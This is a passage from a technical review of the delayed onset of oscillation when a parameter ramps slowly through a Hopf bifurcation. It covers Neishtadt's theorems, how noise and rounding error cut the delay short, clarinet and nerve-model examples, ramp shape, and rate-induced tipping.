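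Simulations agree with the prediction. Goh and colleagues used a version of the equation that also varies in space, with ω₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. They started at μ = −1, for which the entry–exit rule alone predicts a jump at μ = 1. The large oscillations first appeared at μ = 0.5, at the place where the push was strongest.

### What Neishtadt proved in the 1980s

Neishtadt showed that the same kind of route exists near any ordinary Hopf crossing in an analytic system. Close to the threshold, the pair of complex eigenvalues stays non-zero for nearby complex times, so some short level arcs always avoid points where an eigenvalue vanishes. Those arcs guarantee a delay of fixed length in the parameter, however slow the ramp.

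The 1988 part of that work gave formulas for the exit time, assuming that the level routes stay away from singularities. In Berglund's version, the solution stays within order ε of the steady state until just before the predicted exit or the buffer point. One finds the buffer point by starting the ramp earlier and earlier until the level route meets a singularity or violates another of the theorem's conditions.

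In general, this gives only a lower bound on the delay, because the system need not jump where the proof stops working. Berglund notes that under stricter assumptions it is also an upper bound. For Shishkova's equation, the question can be settled by calculating the gap between the two lagging solutions. For most other systems, it remained to be proved that the jump comes at the predicted buffer point.

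### Smooth equations are not enough

All of this relies on analyticity. A function can have derivatives of every order on the real axis and still not extend to complex values, in which case the argument cannot use a path through complex time. In Neishtadt's smooth counterexamples of 1987, the system leaves the steady state at a slow time that approaches the threshold as ε tends to zero.

In the pushed model, the gap at the threshold depends on the size of the push's component, as a function of μ, at frequency ω₀/ε, the frequency of the system's own rotation on the slow time scale. This component is exponentially small if the push is analytic, but it can be much larger if the push is merely smooth.

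Suppose the steady state stands still until the threshold and then begins to move, with the push h(μ) = exp(−1/μ) for positive μ. The motion starts very gently, since every derivative of h is zero at μ = 0, and at μ = 0.05 the push is still only 2 × 10^−9 of its eventual strength. Even so, the gap is of order exp[−√(2ω₀/ε)], apart from less important factors, instead of the much smaller exp(−ω₀²/2ε). Growth past the threshold brings the gap back to order one when μ²/2ε = √(2ω₀/ε), which puts the exit near μ = (8ω₀ε)^¼.

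With ω₀ = 0.5 and a ramp that starts very early, the system reaches a distance of 0.1 at about μ = 0.26 for ε = 0.001, at 0.08 for ε = 0.00001 and at 0.025 for ε = 0.0000001. There is a delay at each rate, but it shrinks toward zero as the ramp slows. An experimenter using the fastest of these ramps might not notice anything unusual, because 0.26 is still a substantial delay. The difference between smooth and analytic equations becomes obvious only on much slower ramps.

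A corner in the equations has a stronger effect. Penalva, Desroches and colleagues (2021), in *Slow passage through a Hopf-like bifurcation in piecewise linear systems*, studied a model made of two linear pieces joined at the threshold. Disturbances shrink at the rate m/2 on one side and grow at the rate k/2 on the other. Each side has its own lagging solution, a straight line with an exact formula. At the join, the two lines are (m + k)ε apart. This gap is about as large as the lag, so the objection at the start of this section is correct for this system.

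Their first theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the longest possible delay. For m = 1 and k = 0.5, the longest delay is between 0.025 and 0.032 at ε = 0.001, and between 0.0035 and 0.0042 at ε = 0.0001. Making the ramp ten times slower therefore shortens the longest delay to between a seventh and an eighth of its previous value. When Penalva and colleagues inserted a third linear piece that joined the two lagging solutions, the delay became as long as the start of the ramp allowed.

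### The generic case

Neishtadt's 2026 theorem deals with a peculiarity of Shishkova's example, in which the eigenvalue vanishes at the complex time −iω₀ but nothing happens to the steady state there. When a parameter instead moves along the real axis and one eigenvalue reaches zero, the steady state typically merges with another and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. Near the merger, the distance between the two states is proportional to the square root of the parameter's distance from the bifurcation.

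The same thing typically happens in complex time. For example, the steady state x = √(1 + τ²) is smooth for every real value of the slow time τ = εt, but at τ = ±i it merges with the other root, −√(1 + τ²). A circuit around either point turns one root into the other, so each point is a branch point of order 2. Neishtadt shows that the steady state generally has a branch point of this kind at the complex time τ_c where the eigenvalue vanishes. Shishkova's example looks like a standard form but is untypical, because two coefficients that are normally non-zero are both zero.

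In Shishkova's example, the eigenvalue near τ_c is proportional to the distance from τ_c, so its integral is proportional to the square of that distance, and four level lines meet at right angles. In the generic case, the eigenvalue is proportional to the square root of the distance and its integral is proportional to the distance to the power 3/2, so three level lines meet at 120°. Two of these three lines reach the real axis, one at a time τ₋ before the threshold and the other at the buffer point τ₊ after it.

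Theorem 1 makes this precise. Suppose a solution starts within some fixed distance of the steady state, at a slow time at least a fixed multiple of ε|ln ε| before τ₋. It soon comes within a distance of order ε of the steady state and stays that close until a multiple of ε|ln ε| before τ₊. It has moved a fixed distance away by a multiple of ε|ln ε| after τ₊.

The conditions are of several kinds.

- The equations are analytic in the fast and slow variables, also for complex values near the steady state.
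- One pair of complex eigenvalues crosses to positive real part at non-zero speed, while the real parts of all other eigenvalues stay negative.
- Inside the region that the level routes cover, the steady state is analytic, the leading eigenvalues are not zero, and neither of them coincides with another eigenvalue. The decaying modes also go on decaying along the level routes.
- The first obstacle at the edge of the region is a single zero of one leading eigenvalue, with its mirror image for the other.
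- The two coefficients that vanish in Shishkova's example are not zero.

A further, more technical condition concerns the shape of the level routes, and Neishtadt explains how to relax it.

The quantity ε|ln ε| is about 0.007 at ε = 0.001 and 0.0001 at ε = 0.00001, so the predicted buffer point becomes accurate quickly as the ramp slows. But the theorem establishes only that suitable multiples exist, without giving their values, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how slow a particular ramp must be for the prediction to be reliable.

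In the proof, the error arises within a distance of about ε^⅔ of τ_c, where the eigenvalue is so close to zero that the linear equation no longer describes the disturbance. Neishtadt replaces it there with a Riccati equation, in which the rate of change depends on the square of the variable. Its solutions can be written with Bessel functions. One special solution follows the steady state along the incoming level line, and a different one follows it along the outgoing line.

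At τ_c the proof switches from the incoming solution to the outgoing one. The two are a distance of order ε^⅓ apart, so the system is now that far from the outgoing solution. Because the outgoing route is level, the distance is still of order ε^⅓ when the route reaches the real axis. The growth rate there is positive, and a disturbance of order ε^⅓ grows to a size independent of ε in a slow time of order ε|ln ε|. In Shishkova's equation, the corresponding distance at the buffer point is √(2πε), which is smaller but takes a slow time of the same order to grow to such a size.

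The prediction for the generic case came before the full proof. Neishtadt discussed the role of the Riccati equation at a congress in 1994, and his 1997 paper with Sidorenko showed the maximal delay numerically in Ziegler's system, a jointed pendulum under a force that turns with it.

Other mathematicians have studied the maximal delay without following solutions around the complex plane. Geometric desingularization replaces a point where the usual approximations fail with a surface on which the motion can be followed in separate pieces. Hayes, Kaper, Szmolyan and Wechselberger used it in 2016 to give a new proof of known results on slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation, and Christiansen and Kristiansen studied generalized Shishkova systems in 2026. According to Neishtadt, both treatments of the maximal delay concern the degenerate case, in which the steady state has no branch point at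 τ_c.

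## How much noise does it take to destroy the delay?

The long delays described so far depend on the disturbance becoming extremely small. When a ramp starts at μ₀ = −0.5 with ε = 0.001, the disturbance at the static threshold is only 5 × 10^−55 of its starting size. In any real apparatus, heat, turbulence and electrical interference constantly perturb the system, so it never gets that close to its steady state.

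### The noise floor

To add noise to the model z′ = (μ + iω)z, suppose that the system receives a stream of random kicks, each unrelated to the ones before it (white noise). Let σ be the strength of the noise, defined so that the kicks alone would raise the mean square of |z| by σ² per unit of time. If M is the mean square over many runs, then

dM/dt = 2μM + σ²

The first term is the decay or growth of the noiseless model, doubled because M is a square. The frequency ω does not appear because rotation changes each kick's direction but not its length.

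If μ stays at a fixed negative value, the two terms balance when M = σ²/(2|μ|), which corresponds to a typical size of σ/√(2|μ|), called the noise floor. Larger disturbances shrink towards this floor but not below it. With σ = 10^−8, the floor at μ = −0.5 is 10^−8. A starting disturbance of 0.001 shrinks to that level by μ = −0.476, after 24 of the 500 time units that the ramp takes to reach the threshold. From then on, the behaviour depends on the noise and no longer on the starting disturbance, so the memory effect disappears.

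The formula for the floor becomes infinite at μ = 0, but μ passes through zero too quickly for the disturbance to follow the formula. The floor levels off near σ/ε^¼ while μ is within about √ε of the threshold. In the example, the disturbance's typical size at the threshold is about 5 × 10^−8, and it grows from there.

### The noise-limited delay

Solving the equation for M along the ramp, and leaving out the starting disturbance, gives

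M = (σ²/ε) exp(μ²/ε) ∫ exp(−s²/ε) ds

where the integral runs from μ₀ to μ. The integrand is a narrow bell curve centred on the threshold, with a width of about √ε. Kicks that arrive earlier have mostly died away by the threshold, and kicks that arrive later have had less time to grow. The jump therefore grows almost entirely out of the noise received within about √ε of the threshold.

Once μ is well past the bell curve, the integral is close to √(πε), and the typical size of the disturbance is

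σ (π/ε)^¼ exp(μ²/2ε)

The disturbance reaches a chosen size R when

μ = √(2ε[ln(R/σ) − ¼ ln(π/ε)])

If R is not very small, ln(1/σ) is much the largest term in the bracket. Dropping the others leaves a rough formula for the noise-limited delay:

delay ≈ √(2ε ln(1/σ))

For σ = 10^−8 and ε = 0.001, this gives 0.19, compared with 0.5 without noise. The table compares the rough formula with the fuller one, taking R = 0.1.

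| Noise strength σ | Delay from the rough formula | μ at which the disturbance reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 10^−8 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 10^−16 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10^−30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 10^−55 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A noise-limited delay varies as the square root of |ln σ|, where σ is the noise level. Doubling it therefore requires reducing the noise from σ to σ⁴, for example from 10^−8 to 10^−32, so better shielding of the apparatus lengthens the delay very little. For the same reason, moderate noise still leaves a substantial delay. At σ = 10^−4, the disturbance does not reach 0.1 until μ = 0.10, where a system held at that μ would oscillate with amplitude 0.32.

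The exit point varies slightly from run to run because the random kicks differ. With σ = 10^−8, four runs in five reach a size of 0.1 between μ = 0.165 and 0.175. The size at the threshold varies several-fold between runs, but growth past it is so steep that a fivefold difference in size shifts the exit by only about 0.01 in μ.

Noise also makes the distinction between analytic and merely smooth equations less important. In the smooth example of the previous section, where the steady state begins to move at the threshold, the gap for ε = 0.001 is of order 10^−14. Noise of 10^−8 is far larger, so it ends the delay before the gap would.

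### Three noise regimes

Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, proved this picture rigorously for the pitchfork bifurcation, at which two new steady states appear, one on each side of the old one. The standard example is x′ = μx − x³. They followed whole paths, whereas earlier work had mostly followed the probability distribution of x at each instant. They proved that nearly all paths stay inside a narrow strip until μ = √ε, then leave the neighbourhood of the old state before μ reaches some multiple of √(ε|ln σ|).

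The delay depends on how σ compares with ε. If the noise is exponentially small, below e^(−K/ε) for some constant K, paths stay near the noiseless solution for a stretch of the ramp that does not shrink as ε does. They follow that solution all the way to its jump only if K exceeds the total decay before the threshold, which is μ₀²/2 in the linear model. In the example, that requires noise below about 5 × 10^−55.

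Noise is intermediate when its strength σ is above exp(−1/ε^p), for some p less than 1, but well below √ε. The delay is then at most of order √(ε|ln σ|), which Berglund and Gentz call "microscopic" because it tends to zero as the ramp slows. In this sense, any noise that is not exponentially small destroys the delay. But this describes the limit of slow ramps. At ε = 0.001 and σ = 10^−8, the microscopic delay is still almost two fifths of the noiseless one.

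When the noise strength σ exceeds about √ε, which is 0.03 in the example, noise dominates near the threshold and it no longer makes sense to speak of a delay. Within √ε of the threshold, the noise spreads paths over a distance of about σ/ε^¼, while the new states are at most about ε^¼ away from the old one. These two distances are equal when σ = √ε, which sets the boundary. With stronger noise, a path can wander between the new states several times before it settles.

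Noise also determines where the system ends up. In the noiseless pitchfork, a system that starts slightly to the right ends up on the right. Berglund and Gentz showed that with intermediate noise, the probability of ending up on each side is exponentially close to one half. A Hopf bifurcation produces an oscillation rather than two separate branches, but in the linear model the oscillation's phase is just as unpredictable, because it depends on the random perturbations near the threshold.

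According to Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, intermediate noise is best for mapping a system's states by sweeping a parameter. With weaker noise, the delay hides part of the new states, while stronger noise blurs the resulting map. They also suggest slowing the ramp until the delay vanishes and using that ramp rate to estimate the noise strength, even when the noise is far too weak to measure directly.

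### From the pitchfork to the Hopf bifurcation

Berglund and Gentz's theorems on the delay cover systems with one variable and a fixed steady state. A Hopf bifurcation needs at least two variables, and in most applications its steady state drifts. For the linear model, the calculation of M above already includes the rotation, so the formula for the noise-limited delay still applies. A drifting steady state changes little, because the formula then applies to the distance from the lagging solution.

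For nonlinear systems with any number of variables, Berglund and Gentz (2001) prove that while all eigenvalues have negative real parts, paths stay with high probability within an ellipsoid around the noiseless solution. The ellipsoid's size is proportional to σ. This is a rigorous form of the noise floor on the stable side of a Hopf bifurcation, but it does not cover the passage through the threshold or the exit. Bergeot and Vergez, whose work on the clarinet is described below, analyze the whole passage using an approximation that reduces the Hopf problem to a pitchfork, and test the result by simulation.

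### Forcing near the natural frequency

A regular signal can end the delay as effectively as random noise, if it has the right frequency. Suppose that a weak signal of strength δ and frequency Ω acts on the system:

z′ = (μ + iω)z + δe^(iΩt)

Seen from a frame that turns with the signal, the signal is a constant push, and the system rotates at the difference Δ = ω − Ω. The equation becomes w′ = (μ + iΔ)w + δ. This is the equation for a steady state moving at constant speed, with Δ in place of the natural frequency and δ in place of ε. The buffer point therefore moves from ω to |Δ|, and the disturbance past the threshold has size

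δ √(2π/ε) exp[(μ² − Δ²)/2ε]

For δ = 10^−8, ε = 0.001 and ω = 0.5, the disturbance reaches 0.1 at μ = 0.52 under a constant push (Ω = 0), at μ = 0.34 under a signal with Ω = 0.2, and at μ = 0.15 under a signal exactly at the natural frequency. All three are equally weak, but the last acts soonest because it alone stays in step with the rotation and pushes outwards on every cycle.

White noise shortens the delay so much because it contains all frequencies in equal strength, including the natural one. The factor exp(−Δ²/2ε) suppresses components more than about √ε away from the natural frequency, so the noise-limited delay depends on how much noise lies within that narrow band. Berglund and Gentz expect that noise whose successive kicks are correlated would leave a delay longer than the microscopic one but shorter than the full one. At a Hopf bifurcation, the length of the delay should depend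 on how the correlation changes the noise near the natural frequency.

Baer, Erneux and Rinzel tested how weak periodic forcing affects the delay in their model of a nerve cell under a rising current. Forcing near the natural frequency shortened the delay, which survived only disturbances no larger than about 10^−7 to 10^−8. The onset of oscillation varied linearly with √(−ln δ), where δ is the amplitude of the forcing. The formula for the noise-limited delay has the same form, with σ in place of δ.

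### Rounding error

Computers also add noise, because they round the result of every operation. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel compared calculations in single precision (about seven significant digits) and quadruple precision (about 34). An error in the seventh digit is about as large as the disturbances that the delay in their model could tolerate, so the choice of precision can change the computed delay.

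The clearest demonstration comes from models of the clarinet. *Prediction of the dynamic oscillation threshold in a clarinet model* (Bergeot, Almeida and colleagues, 2012) derives the blowing pressure at which sound should begin during a steady ramp without noise. In ordinary simulations, sound began at a much lower pressure than the theory predicted. That pressure depended on the ramp rate and hardly at all on the starting pressure, whereas the theory predicts the reverse.

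In *Prediction of the dynamic oscillation threshold in a clarinet model*, a sequel on the influence of noise, Bergeot, Almeida and colleagues (2013) traced the mismatch to rounding. They ran simulations with 7, 15, 30, 100, 500 and 5,000 decimal digits. At 15 digits, roughly what a standard processor provides, the results were far from the noiseless prediction for most of the ramp rates tested. At slow ramp rates, the simulations approached the prediction only with hundreds or thousands of digits.

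To confirm the cause, Bergeot and colleagues ran the model at high precision and added artificial white noise as large as the rounding error of a coarser calculation. The onsets nearly matched those of the coarser calculation, except at seven digits. They also fixed the noise at 10^−30 and varied the precision. Below 30 digits the rounding error determined the onset, and above 30 extra precision made no difference.

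The model updates the pressure once per round trip of the sound wave along the tube. Its silent state loses stability through a flip bifurcation, in which the disturbance changes sign at every step, so this is not strictly a Hopf bifurcation. The logarithm of the disturbance's size still falls before the threshold and rises after it, as in the linear model. Their formula for the onset with noise also matches the one derived above, apart from a constant for how steeply the growth rate rises. They set the exit size R to ε, which turns the bracket into −ln(σ/ε^(5/4)) plus a constant.

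Bergeot and colleagues calculate the onset with and without noise and take the lower value. In comparisons at 15 and 100 digits of precision, this estimate was always within 15% of the simulated pressure, while the noiseless theory was wrong by up to 145% and the static threshold by up to 60%. The onset varied little between runs. With noise of 10^−15 and ε = 0.001, it averaged 0.490 over twenty runs with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with a static threshold of 0.333.

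A simulation of a slow ramp can therefore show a clean, repeatable delay whose length is wrong because it comes from the computer's arithmetic. In the simplest models, computing ln |z| instead of |z| avoids this error, since ln |z| stays moderate in size when |z| is far too small to add accurately to other numbers.

### A reed instrument with turbulent noise

Bergeot and Vergez studied a clarinet model that does have a Hopf bifurcation. It keeps one acoustic mode of the air column and represents turbulence in the airflow as white noise. The pressure in the mouthpiece oscillates quickly while its amplitude changes slowly, so they averaged over each cycle and obtained a single equation for the amplitude x. Averaging removes the phase and turns the Hopf bifurcation into a pitchfork, so the methods of Berglund and Gentz apply.

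Without noise, the entry–exit rule gives an exact answer for the averaged linear equation. Let γ be the blowing pressure as a fraction of the pressure that closes the reed. If the instrument has no acoustic losses, the integral of the growth rate is proportional to (γ − 1)√γ, so the exit is the pressure at which this expression returns to its starting value. In terms of the distance y from the static threshold, with a start at y₀,

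y = ½[1 − y₀ − √(1 + y₀(2 − 3y₀))]

A ramp that starts 0.2 below the threshold has its exit 0.254 above it, because the growth rate levels off as the pressure rises.

With noise, Bergeot and Vergez define the exit as the point where the root mean square of the amplitude regains its starting value x₀. If s is the slope of the growth rate at the threshold, their simpler formula is equivalent to

y = √((2ε/s)[ln(x₀/σ) − ¼ ln(π/(sε))])

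which is again the noise-limited delay, now with R = x₀. A second formula allows for the curvature of the growth rate and requires the solution of a cubic equation. The table shows what the formulas give for the settings of their main simulations, which include some acoustic loss: y₀ = −0.34, x₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.002.

| Noise strength σ | Simpler noise formula | Noise formula with curvature | Noiseless formula |
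|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 10^−6 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 10^−11 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

At the two higher noise levels, the noise determines the exit. At 10^−11, the noise alone would not bring the amplitude back to 0.01 until y = 0.61. The starting disturbance grows to that amplitude sooner, at y = 0.54, so the exit is the same as without noise.

Bergeot and Vergez checked these predictions against 50 runs at each noise level, for both the averaged equation and the full oscillating model. The exits agreed well with the formula that applied in each case. The simpler noise formula predicted exits slightly too early, more so for weaker noise, because a longer delay takes the system further into the range where the growth rate departs from a straight line. With 2,000 runs per noise level, the distribution of pressures at y = 0.15 also matched the predicted bell curve.

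The derivation drops a noise term proportional to 1/x from the averaged equation, although this term is largest when the amplitude is smallest. Restoring it would double the mean square that the noise produces, which would move the exit by only about 0.01 for the cases in the table.

The noiseless formula applies only when the noise is below a threshold, which falls rapidly as the ramp slows. For a start at −0.34, the threshold is 3 × 10^−10 at ε = 0.002, 7 × 10^−17 at ε = 0.001 and 1.4 × 10^−69 at ε = 0.0002. Bergeot and Vergez conclude that simulating the noiseless case at the slowest of these rates would need at least 69 digits of precision. Bergeot and colleagues put the noise in an artificially blown instrument at about 10^−3, so a real clarinet is far from the noiseless regime.

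Their boundary for strong noise differs from that of Berglund and Gentz because of how they define the exit. At ε = 0.002 they place the boundary at σ = 0.0012, while √ε is 0.045. At that noise level, noise holds the amplitude near its starting value of 0.01 even at the threshold, so the delay measured from that value is zero. But an amplitude of 0.01 is small, and the player would not yet hear a full note. A larger reference amplitude would give a higher boundary.

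### Uncertain starting points

Randomness can also be limited to the starting point. An experimenter may not know exactly where a ramp began, or may start repeated ramps at slightly different values. Kuehn (2018), in *Uncertainty Transformation via Hopf Bifurcation in Fast-Slow Systems*, proved theorems on how such a spread of starting points becomes a spread of exit points when no noise acts during the ramp. The theorems apply to the Hopf bifurcation in analytic systems.

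In the standard Hopf model, when ramps start between the mirror image of the buffer point and the threshold, the distribution of exits mirrors the distribution of starts across the threshold. If most of these ramps start far from the threshold and a few start close to it, most jumps come late and a few come early. Ramps that start farther away than this range all exit at the buffer point in the limit of slow ramps. At a small but finite ramp rate, their exits form a narrow peak instead of a single value.

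When ramps start on both sides of the boundary, some jump at the buffer point and the rest jump earlier. Suppose the buffer point is at μ = 0.5 and ramps are equally likely to start anywhere from −0.8 to −0.3. The three fifths that start below −0.5 then jump at 0.5, and the rest jump at values spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5.

Kuehn also showed that some transformations of starting points into exits are impossible. In an analytic system, the exits for a continuous range of starting points cannot all lie the same distance m beyond the mirror images of those points across the threshold. If they did, analyticity would extend the pattern to starts arbitrarily close to the threshold. A ramp starting at the threshold would then exit at m, even though the growth rate is positive from 0 to m and no earlier decay offsets the growth. However, Kuehn constructed systems that send every start in a given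 range to the same chosen exit. In these systems, the growth rate is strongly negative before the threshold and only weakly positive after it, so growth has not yet cancelled the earlier decay when the ramp reaches the buffer point, where the delay ends.

These distributions appear only if the noise during the ramp is weak enough. The exit occurs at the point given by the entry–exit rule, the buffer point or the noise-limited delay, whichever comes first. In the example with starts from −0.8 to −0.3, noise of 10^−8 at ε = 0.001 would make nearly all the jumps occur at about μ = 0.17, regardless of where each ramp began.

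## Does a faster ramp postpone the jump or hasten it?

In 1849 Emil du Bois-Reymond found that a nerve fibre needs a larger current to fire when the current rises very slowly, as Bilinsky (2012) recounts in *Dynamic Hopf Bifurcation in Spatially Extended Excitable Systems from Neuroscience*. A faster ramp therefore made the jump occur at a lower current. The noise-limited delay, however, grows as √ε, so a faster ramp postpones the jump. Under the entry–exit rule, the ramp rate does not affect where the jump occurs. These results are consistent because each applies to a different combination of ramp rate and noise.

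### Two regimes

*Effect of the shape of mouth pressure variation on dynamic oscillation threshold* (Bergeot, Almeida and Vergez, 2014) distinguishes two regimes, using names that go back to work by Baesens in 1991. In the deterministic regime, noise has no effect and the delay does not depend on the ramp rate. In the sweep-dominant regime, noise shortens the delay, and a faster ramp postpones the jump.

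A system is in whichever regime gives the earlier jump. In the linear model, the changeover comes where the noise-limited delay equals the distance |μ₀| from the start of the ramp to the threshold:

ε = μ₀²/(2 ln(1/σ))

Ramps faster than this are deterministic, and slower ones are sweep-dominant. If the ramp starts at −0.5, the changeover is at ε = 0.0078 with noise of 10^−7, roughly the rounding error of single precision. With noise of 10^−34, roughly the rounding error of quadruple precision, it is at ε = 0.0016. The 27 extra digits therefore let a simulation match the noiseless theory only for ramps up to about five times slower.

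Jakobsson and Guttman found both regimes in a 1980 study of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard detailed model of a nerve membrane. As they slowed the current ramp, the firing threshold first rose and then fell. Squid nerve fibres showed the same pattern. Bilinsky reports that Baer, Erneux and Rinzel traced the fall in the simulations to rounding error. The 1980 simulations used single-precision arithmetic, which added an error at each time step, and slower ramps took more steps. In double precision, the threshold stayed high until the ramp was much slower. In real nerve fibres, the random opening and closing of ion channels has the same effect as rounding error.

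This explains the fall at slow ramp rates but not the rise before it. Noiseless nerve models jump earlier when the ramp is faster, although the ramp rate should make no difference in the deterministic regime. The rule is exact only in the limit of slow ramps, and the leading correction is large in these models.

In the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, the correction arises because the slow recovery variable w lags as the current rises, which puts the voltage v above its steady value by about 20ε for the settings given earlier. At ε = 0.0005 that is only 0.01, but the growth rate rises with v, so the disturbance shrinks slightly less before the threshold and grows slightly more after it. Over the whole ramp, this makes the disturbance about 2,000 times larger than the entry–exit integral predicts.

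Suppose the cell starts at rest and the onset is the point where the oscillation reaches a size of 0.3. The integral alone puts the onset at a current of 0.516. With the correction, the onset comes at about 0.51 for ε = 0.0001, 0.49 for ε = 0.0005 and 0.45 for ε = 0.001. The value for ε = 0.0005 matches the 0.490 that Baer, Erneux and Rinzel found. The correction does not lower the onset in every system. In the linear model, a faster ramp makes the jump happen slightly later.

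### Distance and elapsed time

A faster ramp reaches the jump sooner even when the delay is longer, because the delay is a distance in μ and a faster ramp covers it in less time. The table shows the delay and the elapsed time for the linear model started at μ = −0.5.

| Ramp rate ε | Delay without noise | Elapsed time past the threshold | Delay with noise of 10^−8 | Elapsed time past the threshold |
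|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.019 | 1,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.061 | 610 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.19 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

In the last row the noise is too weak to matter, because the starting disturbance causes the jump first. In the rows above it, a ramp a hundred times faster makes the delay in the parameter ten times larger but reaches the jump in a tenth of the time. The elapsed time is √(2 ln(1/σ)/ε), which falls as ε rises.

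A faster ramp also makes the jump larger and quicker. At μ = 0.019, the system jumps to an oscillation of amplitude 0.14, and the disturbance takes about 120 time units to grow tenfold. At μ = 0.19, the amplitude is 0.44 and tenfold growth takes 12 time units. Someone watching for the first visible oscillation would therefore have a tenth of the time to respond on the faster ramp.

Elapsed time matters most when the unstable range has an upper end, because a fast enough ramp can then leave the range before the disturbance has grown. Bonciolini and Noiray (2018), in *Bifurcation Dodge*, did this with a laboratory gas burner that produces intense sound at about 250 Hz for intermediate air flows and is stable above and below them. When they took more than 5 seconds to raise the air flow, the sound was as strong at each flow as if they had held the flow fixed. When the ramp took 1.19 seconds,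 the sound came late and stayed weaker, and when it took 0.16 seconds, the sound hardly developed. Their rule of thumb is that the ramp must take less time than 2π divided by the largest growth rate. They doubt that this is practical in real engines, where disturbances grow about as fast as in their burner but the flow changes much more slowly.

Without noise, the system passes through the unstable range more safely on a slower ramp. Suppose the growth rate, integrated over the parameter, is −0.125 before the threshold and +0.05 across the whole unstable range. The disturbance then leaves the range at exp(−0.075/ε) times its starting size, and this factor shrinks as the ramp slows. Adding noise of 10^−8 reverses the effect of ramp speed. Noise received near the threshold grows by a factor of exp(0.05/ε), which reaches 10^8 at about ε = 0.0027. The system therefore jumps on ramps slower than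 this and passes safely on much faster ones.

Nerve models also stop firing repeatedly above a certain current. Vallbo showed in 1964 that some excitable tissues never fire if the current rises too slowly, however large it becomes. Bilinsky called this "complete accommodation" and predicted it for some models of a nerve fibre without noise. If delayed loss of stability were the cause in living tissue, noise would have to be weak enough for the current to rise slowly through the whole firing range without triggering firing.

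### Ramps that speed up or slow down

Ramps outside the laboratory rarely run at a constant speed. Baer and Gaekel (2008), in *Slow acceleration and deacceleration through a Hopf bifurcation*, showed that acceleration raises the parameter value at which oscillations begin and deceleration lowers it. Both effects follow from the entry–exit integral. An accelerating ramp covers the same distance more slowly before the bifurcation than after it, so it has to go further past the bifurcation for growth to cancel the earlier decay.

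For ramps that follow a power of time, the integral has a simple answer. Let the growth rate equal the distance p from the threshold, let s = εt be slow time, and let the ramp be

p = −d + s^k

The total change in the logarithm of the disturbance is the integral of p over slow time, divided by ε. The exit comes at the slow time S when this integral is zero:

S^(k+1)/(k+1) − dS = 0

This gives S^k = (k + 1)d, and subtracting d puts the exit at p = kd. For a steady ramp (k = 1), the exit is as far past the bifurcation as the start was before it. The exit is twice as far past for the accelerating ramp (εt)² that Baer and Gaekel studied, and half as far for their decelerating ramp √(εt). For a start at −0.5, the steady, accelerating and decelerating ramps give exits at 0.5, 1 and 0.25, if no buffer point comes first. In *Slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation in spatially extended excitable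 systems*, Bilinsky and Baer therefore treat the onset as a function of both the ramp's starting value and its shape.

Baer and Gaekel applied the result to elliptic bursting, in which a nerve cell alternates between silence and bursts of spikes. During each silence, a slow current inside the cell drifts past the firing threshold along a curved path, and the delay determines how long the silence lasts. According to Bilinsky, their estimates of the silence's length agreed very well with numerical solutions.

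Baer and Gaekel say that their results extend to every system in which slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation causes the onset. That is too broad if it includes noisy systems. Once noise sets the size of the disturbance at the threshold, the timing of the jump depends on how fast the parameter moves at the threshold and beyond, not on how much time it spent on the stable side.

Bergeot and colleagues saw this difference in a clarinet model when they compared a steady rise in blowing pressure with one that starts fast and levels off exponentially, as a player's might at the start of a note. Both took the same time to reach 99% of the final pressure. Without noise, sound began at about 0.7 of the pressure that closes the reed for the levelling profile and at about 0.9 for the steady one, as Baer and Gaekel's result would suggest. With noise, sound began at a higher pressure for the levelling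 profile than for the steady one. At the static threshold, one third of the closing pressure, the levelling profile is still rising about three times as fast as the steady one, and in the sweep-dominant regime a faster crossing means a later jump.

The levelling profile produced sound sooner in both regimes when onset was measured in time rather than pressure. A player who wants a quick attack therefore benefits from a fast initial rise, even if the note begins at a higher pressure. Bergeot and colleagues consider the comparison preliminary, partly because matching the profiles differently could change the result.

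### Onset before the static threshold

In every example so far, the jump has come after the static threshold. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel found two cases in the FitzHugh–Nagumo model where it can come before. When the oscillations at the threshold are very slow, firing can begin at a current near 0.225, below the static threshold of 0.25.

A faster ramp can hasten the jump in a cell with slow oscillations because the voltage runs ahead of its steady value. This lead is roughly ε/b, where ε is the ramp speed and b sets the speed of the recovery variable. The oscillation frequency at the threshold is close to √b, so a cell with slow oscillations has a small b and a large lead. The ramp can then push the voltage into the range where disturbances grow while the current is still below the threshold. The buffer point is also close to the threshold when the frequency is low, so there is little delay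 to offset the lead.

The other case has a low value of γ, the constant that limits how far the recovery variable w rises for a given voltage. If γ is close to zero, a cell has nearly the same resting voltage at any constant current, so the static threshold is very high. Under a ramp, w must rise as fast as the current does, which requires a voltage of about ε/b. Stability then depends on the ramp rate ε rather than the current. The cell fires if ε/b exceeds the voltage at which disturbances begin to grow, and otherwise stays quiet. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel put the critical ramp rate at 0.038 for their low-γ case.

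### Leaving a state that is still stable

A cell that fires in this way leaves a steady state that would be stable if the current stopped rising. This is rate-induced tipping, in which a system departs from a moving state because it cannot keep up with it. In delayed loss of stability, the system keeps up well but eventually departs because the state it follows has become unstable. Ramping below the critical rate therefore prevents rate-induced tipping, but a delayed jump can still occur if the parameter ends up beyond the static threshold.

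Antidze, Hennessy and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a coral reef ecosystem*, analysed a model that contains both. It follows the populations of plant-eating fish, algae and coral while fishing increases. At any fixed level of fishing in the range they considered, the reef has two stable states, one in which all three coexist and one with only algae.

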